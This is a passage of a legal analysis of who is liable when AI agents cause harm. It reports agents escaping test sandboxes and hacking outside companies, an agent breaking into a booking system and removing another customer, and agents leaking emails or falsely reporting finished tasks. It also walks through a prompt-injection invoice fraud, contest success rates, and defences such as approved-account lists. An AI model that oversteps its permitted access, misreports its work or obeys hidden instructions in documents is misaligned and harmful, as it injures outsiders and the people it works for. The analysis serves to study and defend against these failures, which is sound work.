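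The agents were therefore still pursuing the test's goal, but by means that nobody had allowed. This makes the attack easier to connect to OpenAI's decisions than if the agents had developed an unrelated aim. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards failed, but that is not an admission of negligence. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, although he fears more attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

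Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by AI models between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. It also faults the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. The victims, organisations that had no part in the tests, would probably find the configuration error easier to use in court than the models' behaviour, because setting up a network is an ordinary task that people can do carefully or carelessly.

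One of Meta's models hacked an outside business during a cybersecurity test. Meta told the Independent Tribune that Irregular, the contractor running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. Google also confirmed that its models had entered companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that the models had hacked three companies.

The Australian fitness-class case is different because an ordinary user set the task. Axios reports in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Axios does not name the agent's provider or report that any company has accepted responsibility.

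### What hacking laws require

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises its central offence as obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

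The Act also punishes someone who recklessly damages a computer, but only if they intentionally entered it without authorisation. A separate offence of sending harmful code or commands requires an intention to cause damage. A company that recklessly deploys an agent therefore does not commit any of these offences by recklessness alone.

#### From an agent's choice to a company's intent

American prosecutors normally prove a company's intent by proving the intent of an employee who was acting within their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. To convict OpenAI over the July attack, they would have to find an employee who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The staff who ran the test wanted the agents to hack, but presumably only the test's own targets.

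The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, but their choice probably cannot substitute for human intent. An agent is not an employee, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions. Law firms that the Independent Tribune consulted said no court has decided how to determine intent when a program, rather than a human, causes an intrusion.

Prosecutors have an easier case when a person uses an agent as a hacking tool. Under US federal law, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had done it. A company could also face prosecution if its staff learned that agents were attacking someone and deliberately let them continue. Staff who merely failed to notice may have been negligent, but they did not intend the access.

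#### The civil claim and its limits

Victims can sue under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecution. A company in Hugging Face's position would usually rely on a loss of at least $5,000, one of the requirements listed in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems counts towards that sum, so losses from a serious break-in could easily reach it.

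Intent is the harder requirement. A civil claimant has to prove a violation of the CFAA, including intentional access, although only on the balance of probabilities. The CFAA also bars civil claims under it for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, so a victim cannot avoid the intent requirement by arguing that the company built its agent carelessly. The victim can still sue for negligence under state law.

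#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this. Starting an AI agent fits the first element quite well, because it causes a computer to perform a function. But the user who asked for a place in a fitness class would still have a defence if he did not know that the agent would enter the booking system without permission.

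The Computer Misuse Act has a more serious offence for impairing a computer's operation. Recklessness about the impairment can be enough for that offence, but the defendant must know that the act itself is unauthorised. The Act gives victims no claim for compensation, so they would generally have to rely on negligence, where English courts restrict recovery for purely financial loss.

### Entering a website against its owner's wishes

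The first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can buy goods on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025. The agent had users' permission to use their accounts, but not Amazon's.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decided that a website's owner can withdraw a company's permission to access the site, even if users have shared their passwords with that company. A company that continues to access the site after a formal demand to stop can violate the CFAA. The trial court applied this reasoning to Comet and temporarily banned it from Amazon customers' accounts.

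On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the page. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They reached the same conclusion under California's computer-access statute.

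Another reading was also plausible. At the hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer that question, because it had decided that the person using the agent gained access, not the agent.

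The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They thought a broader reading would depart from the CFAA's purpose of preventing hacking and could expose ordinary users to prosecution. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result, having earlier called the trial court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to deal with agentic AI.

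Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is preliminary. The judges found Amazon unlikely to win, expressly limited that conclusion to the evidence so far, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

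The decision is unlikely to help OpenAI much, because no outside customer directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they were working in OpenAI's own research environment. If the person or company directing an agent counts as the one who gains access, a court could well decide that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

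The provider in the Australian case would have a stronger argument under American law. If its agent worked as Comet does, a court could find that the user had accessed the booking system. The user could reply that he had asked only for a place in a class and had never intended a break-in. Both arguments might succeed, and then neither the provider nor the user would be liable under the CFAA.

### California's case against OpenAI

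On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets public authorities ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Neither law requires California to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone.

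Bonta's case is about decisions people made before the attack. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, but removed safeguards from the experimental versions and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

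According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. California could argue that OpenAI knowingly ran the risk if engineers saw the signs and carried on, but if nobody saw them, the evidence supports a case about poor monitoring. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

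The complaint also alleges other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to or attacked code databases, information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily break-ins, since an agent can escape its operators' control without harming an outsider. He alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all these incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

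#### How strong the claims are

California's deception claim is relatively conventional. The state can compare OpenAI's public promises about testing with what the company did, and internal records should settle much of the dispute.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Courts have traditionally applied public nuisance law to problems such as pollution and blocked roads, but California judges have also applied it to products. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld an order requiring former makers of lead paint to pay for removing it from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. In 2021, however, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids.

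Bonta would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, not just Hugging Face. This may be why he stresses the other incidents so heavily. A single attack that has ended is weak grounds for an order to remove a continuing danger, but repeated losses of control suggest it could happen again.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state also seeks civil penalties. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to get damages.

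OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected the danger.

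Other states may follow. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding information about the incident. The coalition says OpenAI had "released" the model, but OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype. The disagreement could affect a product liability claim, which usually depends on the company having supplied the product to someone. It matters less for California's claims, which concern how OpenAI ran its business.

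### Subpoenas and a White House notice

The FTC can also act without proving criminal intent. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation of lawbreaking.

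The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A company can deceive customers by promising security it does not provide, and US authorities have often sued companies on that basis after a breach, as the Independent Tribune notes. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the injury outweighs the benefits. Someone whose private files leak after an agent attacks a hosting company could hardly have avoided that injury. The FTC would have a harder case if an agent attacked a business without affecting any consumers.

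Even a successful FTC case may leave victims uncompensated. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to go directly to court does not allow it to recover money for consumers. The FTC can still obtain orders to stop a practice, and it can seek compensation through a slower and narrower procedure.

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the notice came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force warned that it would not tolerate slow reporting, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

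The White House notice gives companies a political reason to repair damage quickly, but it cannot by itself create a right to sue. A victim who thinks a repair is inadequate would need another legal basis for a claim. The safety commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding", cannot by itself create a right to sue either.

The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". That can work only if current law makes them liable.

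### Would anyone be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law when he testified at a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his view that the FTC Act and state tort law could be a basis for holding AI companies accountable. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, because it can apply old principles to new situations.

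Ohm and Weil are closer than these remarks suggest. Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he asked Congress to impose strict liability on AI developers. The evidence supports Weil on criminal law. A company whose staff neither wanted nor knew about an intrusion has probably not committed a federal hacking offence, even if it was very careless.

State negligence law can apply to some of this conduct. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He thinks negligence law can still push companies to test more and control their systems better, as it has in computer security.

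Proving carelessness may be easier after an escape from a sandbox than after an accident in ordinary use. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the event without studying the software. A sandbox is meant to keep an agent away from outside systems, so a judge might similarly infer from an escape that someone had set up or monitored the sandbox badly. The inference is weaker when a customer uses an agent on the open internet, where it is supposed to visit other people's websites.

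After the 2026 incidents, a lab that ran a similar test in 2027 could hardly claim that an escape from its sandbox was unforeseeable. In California, AB 316 would also stop the lab from blaming the AI.

Negligence law still has the gaps that Alice's case exposed. A court may treat a hacked company's repair bills and lost business as purely financial loss. And if an agent finds a route into a stranger's servers that no competent engineer would have anticipated, perhaps nobody will have to pay. Weil's warning is accurate in that situation, but it doesn't apply to a company that ignored evidence of earlier escapes.

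### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to close part of the gap by amending the CFAA. They announced their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as already introduced, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described the senators as still planning to introduce it.

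Before the hearing, Hawley said the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. He regards agents as products, and told the hearing that if a recklessly made agent shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's provisions in more detail. An agent's "operator", which seems to mean a deployer or user, would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

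The rule for developers is stricter than the phrase "reckless design" suggests. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which can also cover people who were unaware of the risk. A developer could therefore be convicted for failing to discover what its agent could do and failing to restrain it. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but judges are often reluctant to read a criminal statute as punishing people who did not know what made their conduct wrong.

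The rules would apply differently to the incidents of 2026. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents were able to hack, because it was testing that ability. A trial under the developer's rule would therefore mostly concern whether the sandbox and the monitoring were reasonable safeguards. The Australian user would probably not be liable as an operator unless he knew what his agent was likely to do, and the agent's developer would be the more likely defendant.

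The bill would also have to deal with the CFAA's ban on civil claims for negligent software design. Without a clear exception, developers could argue that the ban rules out claims about inadequate safeguards. 葉 reports that the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. This would be unusual for state attorneys general, who do not normally prosecute federal crimes.

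The bill's prospects are uncertain. Most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee emphasised competition with China, according to Roll Call, and the White House opposes new regulation.

Ohm's proposals differ somewhat from the bill. According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The CFAA already lets victims sue over intentional hacking, so the change would help them most if it also removed the need to prove a human's intent. Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths. That would cover a patient seriously injured when an agent disables a hospital's systems, but Hugging Face would still have to prove fault to recover its repair costs.

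## Who pays when an outsider deceives or takes over the agent?

No outsider tricked the agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026. When a criminal does deceive an agent, the criminal is an obvious wrongdoer, but the victim can rarely find them.

Suppose a bicycle workshop in Ireland subscribes to a purchasing agent that reads invoices and pays them by bank transfer. The agent may spend up to €5,000 at a time without approval. The workshop owes its brake supplier €4,800. A thief who has learned of the order emails a fraudulent invoice in the supplier's name. In text that a human reader would not notice, the thief tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that the workshop's owner has approved the new account. The agent pays €4,800 to the thief. A month later the real supplier asks for its money, and the thief's account is empty.

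The agent did not exceed any spending limit, and paying suppliers was its job. The payment would have looked normal in a list of the week's expenses.

### The thief and the unpaid supplier

The thief is liable to the workshop for fraud and has committed a crime. It usually makes no difference that the thief deceived software rather than a person. In England, for example, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human is involved. Recovering the money is harder. A bank can sometimes freeze stolen money if the victim reports the theft within hours, but the workshop learned of it a month later.

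The supplier delivered the brakes and did nothing wrong. Paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt, so the workshop still owes the supplier €4,800. As the deployer, the workshop therefore bears the loss first.

The workshop might owe less if the supplier's own carelessness had helped the thief. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer bought twenty vehicles and wired the price to a hacker writing from the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the fraud, and to divide the loss accordingly. The thief in the workshop's case didn't use the supplier's account, so the workshop has to seek compensation from the provider, the model developer or its own bank.

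### Four frauds with the same result

The same €4,800 could have disappeared in other ways. Each of them puts a different party in the best position to prevent the loss.

| Type of attack | What happens in the workshop's case | Who could best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice fraud | The invoice openly gives a new account number, which might also have fooled a bookkeeper | The workshop, by phoning the supplier about new account details; the bank, by checking the account name |
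| Prompt injection | Hidden text in the invoice redirects the agent | The provider, by limiting what the agent can do on the strength of a stranger's document; the model developer, by training the model to resist |
| Stolen credentials | The thief logs in as the owner and orders the payment | Whoever let the password leak, or the provider if it asked for nothing beyond a password |
| Compromised tool | The thief has altered the program that extracts account numbers from invoices | The tool provider, by securing its program; the provider, by vetting the tools it connects |

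In the last two cases the model may have worked perfectly, so evidence about how well it resists hidden instructions would be irrelevant. For ordinary fraud, the provider can argue that it sold a purchasing agent, not a fraud detector. That argument is weaker if the provider advertised the agent as a replacement for a bookkeeper, because careful bookkeepers check new account details.

Real attacks may combine these methods. The thief's invoice had both a false account number in plain view and hidden text. The provider could argue that its agent would have paid even without the hidden text, so the agent's weakness to it made no difference. To answer that, the workshop would need the agent's logs, or an expert to run the same invoice through the agent with the hidden text removed.

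### Why an agent follows a stranger's text

Conventional payment software stores an account number in a field that can hold only an account number, so nothing a thief types there can become a command. A language model instead receives the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the invoice as one sequence of text, and it generates its next step from the whole sequence.

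Providers label the source of each part of the text, and developers train models to give their users' instructions priority over anything in a document. This training makes the model likely to follow that priority but does not guarantee it. Filtering out every instruction would not work either, because a useful agent has to act on what documents contain. An invoice due on Friday contains both information and a request for payment that the workshop wants the agent to carry out. The model has to identify from context which requests serve its user, and attackers write text designed to make it get this wrong.

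Models from different companies share this weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports general attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 test scenarios and against several model families. The paper interprets this as a sign of a basic problem in how models follow instructions.

### How often attacks succeed

The figures come from a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize fund. The 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine companies. In each scenario, an agent had a harmless task, and the attacker could write text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. For example, one agent had to look for urgent messages, and the attacker's text had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read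 and leave that email out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lowest rate is a problem if attacks are easy to repeat. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a thief who sent 100 invoices to agents running on the most resistant model would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Against the least resistant model, ten invoices would give the thief a 59% chance.

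A real thief would probably succeed less often per attempt than the contestants, who could read the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. But they did not test attackers who send follow-up messages, and they switched off most models' extended reasoning, which could have raised or lowered the success rates. The companies have since replaced the models in the contest, so the exact rates are a poor guide to an agent that a workshop buys in December 2026.

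AI companies helped design and sponsor the contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, so the contest was not fully independent. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled their order, which should have kept anyone from steering attacks towards a competitor.

#### How much defences help

The least resistant model was deceived 17 times as often as the most resistant one. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and easy to deceive. A provider therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is safer, and has to compare how easily each model is deceived.

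Claims that a defence stops every attack deserve suspicion. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past several defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. A test with a fixed list of old attacks mostly measures whether the defence blocks those particular attacks. In the contest, where participants could adapt, successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate until the end.

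#### Agents that simply did as they were asked

Outsiders can turn some agents against their owners without using hidden text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents built with OpenClaw. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted use of a computer, and both their owners and strangers could write to them.

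When strangers made requests that did not look openly harmful, the agents carried out most of them. One researcher complained to an agent about lost emails, accused it of violating his privacy and stressed that time was short. The agent sent him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for the email instead.

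In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent promised to delete a stranger's secret. It reset its own email program and reported success, but the message was still on the mail server. The study also records attacks that failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help fake an email's sender.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and gave their agents far more freedom than a cautious company would. Their results are still relevant to the workshop because the agents judged who was entitled to give orders largely from what people wrote to them. The thief exploited the same habit by stating in the invoice that the owner had approved the new account.

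### What reasonable care requires when no defence is complete

Negligence law does not require perfect safety, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the provider was careless. But the provider cannot excuse itself by pointing out that nobody knows how to make a model immune to attack, because it can put precautions outside the model that work even when the model has been fooled.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, recommends having the language model interpret the user's goal and propose a payment. Separate software with fixed rules would then check whether the payment is allowed before the money moves.

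For the workshop, the most useful rule would be a list of approved bank accounts. The hidden text might still lead the model to propose a payment to the thief, but the software would refer the payment to the owner because the account was not on the list. The agent must not be able to edit the list, or the thief would tell it to add the account. The spending limit, also a fixed rule, prevented the thief from taking €50,000 but did not control who received the money.

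The American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) helps to decide whether the provider had to offer such a list. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €4,800 to an attack like this, so the expected loss is €480,000 a year. If the list would prevent most of that loss and costs €60,000 a year, including the time customers spend approving accounts, the provider should have built it. Both sides would need evidence from real use to estimate the 1%, because it also depends on how many thieves try, which the contest results don't show.

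The owner's approval may not stop a fraudulent payment. If the agent asks her to confirm "brake supplier, €4,800, due Friday", she will say yes, because she does owe that money. The hidden text may have shaped the message she sees, so the payment software, not the model, should write the request and state prominently that the account is new. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, similarly advises providers to pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual.

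The bank's own check could also have helped. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account before sending a transfer. If the agent entered the supplier's name, the bank should have returned a warning. A human might have stopped there, but a model that had just read a convincing explanation for the new account might have continued. A careful provider would make such a warning stop the payment automatically.

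What the companies knew about their own products also matters. A model developer that measures how often hidden text fools its model should give the provider the results, and a provider that picks a model that is easier to fool than most needs a good reason. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further and proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety design as evidence of whether the people behind it took reasonable care. That would suit this case, because a judge can understand a missing list of approved accounts without knowing how the model works.

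According to IMDA's group, a deployer could also fall below the required standard by choosing an unsuitable use for its agent. A bank's treasury department has experts who should easily see the risk of letting software pay bills on the basis of emails from strangers. The owner of a bicycle workshop relies on what the provider tells her. Few courts would expect her to know what prompt injection is, but she should still know about fake invoices, which are much older than AI.

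### When the thief's crime excuses the provider

The provider will argue that the thief caused the loss. Courts once readily treated deliberate crimes as superseding causes, which are later events that relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In a 1910 Kentucky case, gasoline leaked from a railway's derailed tank car, and a man then struck a match. The court thought the railway could be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

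American courts now mostly ask whether an outsider's crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that hands out room keys without checking who is asking cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the check is meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, an agent that reads strangers' documents and moves money needs restrictions mainly because one of those strangers may be a thief. If the provider was careless about instructions hidden in those documents, a thief's use of them should not excuse it.

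The result can differ if the thief commits a different kind of crime. Suppose the thief had bribed the workshop's accountant to approve the false account. The agent's weakness to hidden text would not have contributed to the loss, however careless the provider had been about it.

English judges, whose decisions Irish courts often consult, are more cautious. They start from the principle that people have no general duty to protect others from criminals, but they make exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals started a fire there that damaged the neighbours'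 buildings. The owner had no contract with the neighbours and did not know that vandals had lit fires there before.

The provider resembles the decorator. It has a contract with the workshop, it controls the software through which the thief got in, and the danger is well known in its industry. The model developer resembles the cinema's owner in having no contract with the workshop, but it tests its models against such attacks, so it can hardly claim ignorance of them.

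California's AB 316 still lets a company argue that another person was at fault, so it would not settle who pays. In some American states, a jury may also assign part of the blame to the criminal. If a jury found the provider 40% responsible and the thief 60%, the workshop might recover only €1,920 from the provider and have to collect the rest from a thief who has disappeared.

### Claims against the provider and the model developer

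The workshop's best claim against the provider is for breach of contract. Irish law normally implies a promise that a business will supply its services with due skill and care. A customer can recover a purely financial loss for breach of contract without proving the special relationship that negligence law requires. Unless the provider's terms exclude the claim, the court would mainly have to decide whether a careful company would have sold a purchasing agent that could pay any account.

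The strength of the workshop's claim would depend on the type of fraud. The claim is strong for the hidden instruction, and reasonable for the compromised tool if the provider chose that tool and never examined it. If the thief logged in with a password that the owner had also used on a hacked shopping website, the provider could reply that the order appeared to come from its customer. The workshop would then have to show that a password alone was too little protection for an account that can move money.

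The workshop would find it much harder to recover its loss from the model developer. The loss is purely financial, and the developer has no contract with the workshop and has told it nothing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also considers developers unlikely to be liable for uses that companies further down the chain failed to test, which would count against the claim. The workshop could try to rely on any public claims by the developer about its model's resistance to attack, but it would have to prove that it had read them and that the developer expected businesses like the workshop to rely on them. In practice, the provider is more likely than the workshop to pursue the developer, under the contract between them.

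### When a security flaw makes a product defective

The workshop has no claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because it is a business and its loss is purely economic. The Directive matters when an attack causes harm it covers, for example if the owner also uses the provider's personal assistant at home and hidden text in an email makes the assistant delete her private letters.

When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the safety requirements that apply to the product, including cybersecurity requirements. A weakness that lets a stranger delete a customer's files through an email can therefore be a defect, even if the assistant works well for customers who are not attacked. The provider's liability for missing updates includes security updates.

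The Directive is clearer than negligence law about the thief's role. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. The owner can recover her whole covered loss from the provider, without having to collect a 60% share from the thief. The provider may then pursue the thief.

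As with the father who lost his photographs, a court could reduce or even refuse her compensation if she was at fault, for instance because she had not installed an update that would have prevented the damage. She could hardly be faulted for failing to notice invisible text. A court might find her at fault, however, if the assistant had warned her that an email looked malicious and she had told it to carry on.

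The provider could still argue that the assistant was not defective. If every agent on the market sometimes follows hidden instructions, the public cannot be entitled to expect one that never does. The owner could answer that people are entitled to expect an assistant not to delete files permanently because of an email. The defence for undiscoverable defects should not help the provider, because prompt injection is a well-known flaw, even though nobody has fully fixed it.

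### Whether the payment was authorised

A bank generally has to return money that left an account without the customer's authority. If the customer authorised the payment, even by mistake, the customer usually bears the loss. When an agent makes the payment, it is hard to tell which rule applies, because the workshop authorised the agent to pay suppliers but would never have agreed to pay a thief.

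The bank sees an order with the right credentials for a normal amount. It may know what the agent spent but not what the customer allowed the agent to spend. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) identifies this problem in retail payments. Pinsent Masons suggests asking first whether the user gave the agent a mandate, and then whether the mandate covered each payment.

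The second part of that test depends heavily on the wording of the mandate. If the workshop told its agent to "pay invoices up to €5,000", the fraudulent invoice arguably fits. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. Even under that mandate, the parties could dispute whether the payment was covered, because the thief copied a real order and changed only the account. An instruction to pay approved suppliers at their known accounts would clearly exclude the payment.

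#### American consumers

If the owner lived in Ohio and let a shopping agent use her personal debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, would apply. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or code to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

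*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), makes a consumer fully liable if she lets a relative or co-worker use her card and that person exceeds the authority she gave. But it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card or code from her by fraud.

A hijacked agent fits neither rule well. The bank would compare it to the co-worker, since the owner chose to give it her card. The owner would reply that the thief initiated the transfer by using the agent. But the thief never held her card or learned its number, so the rule on fraud does not clearly apply. Both rules also use the word "person", which software is not, although a bank could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the card.

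Goodwin considers it largely settled that users, rather than banks, are responsible for what happens after they give their credentials to a third party, whether human or AI. But its analysis concerns agents that misjudge what their users want. The consumer has a better argument when a thief is controlling the agent, though no court appears to have tested it.

She would be safer with a credit card, because the separate rules for credit cards let a consumer dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if the payment was authorised. Under those rules, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which could easily include a hijacked agent. To dispute the charge, she would only have to prove that she had paid for brakes and received none, without proving anything about hidden text or the agent's authority. In practice the merchant loses the money,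 and if the merchant is a thief who has vanished, its payment processor or bank may bear the loss.

At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, the payments company FIS argued that the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent used should determine who is liable, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). This approach would spare banks a new set of rules, but two victims of the same hidden text could get opposite results because one paid by debit card and the other by credit card.

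#### American businesses

Bank transfers by American businesses come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), makes an order binding if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. Even an unauthorised order can bind the customer, provided that:

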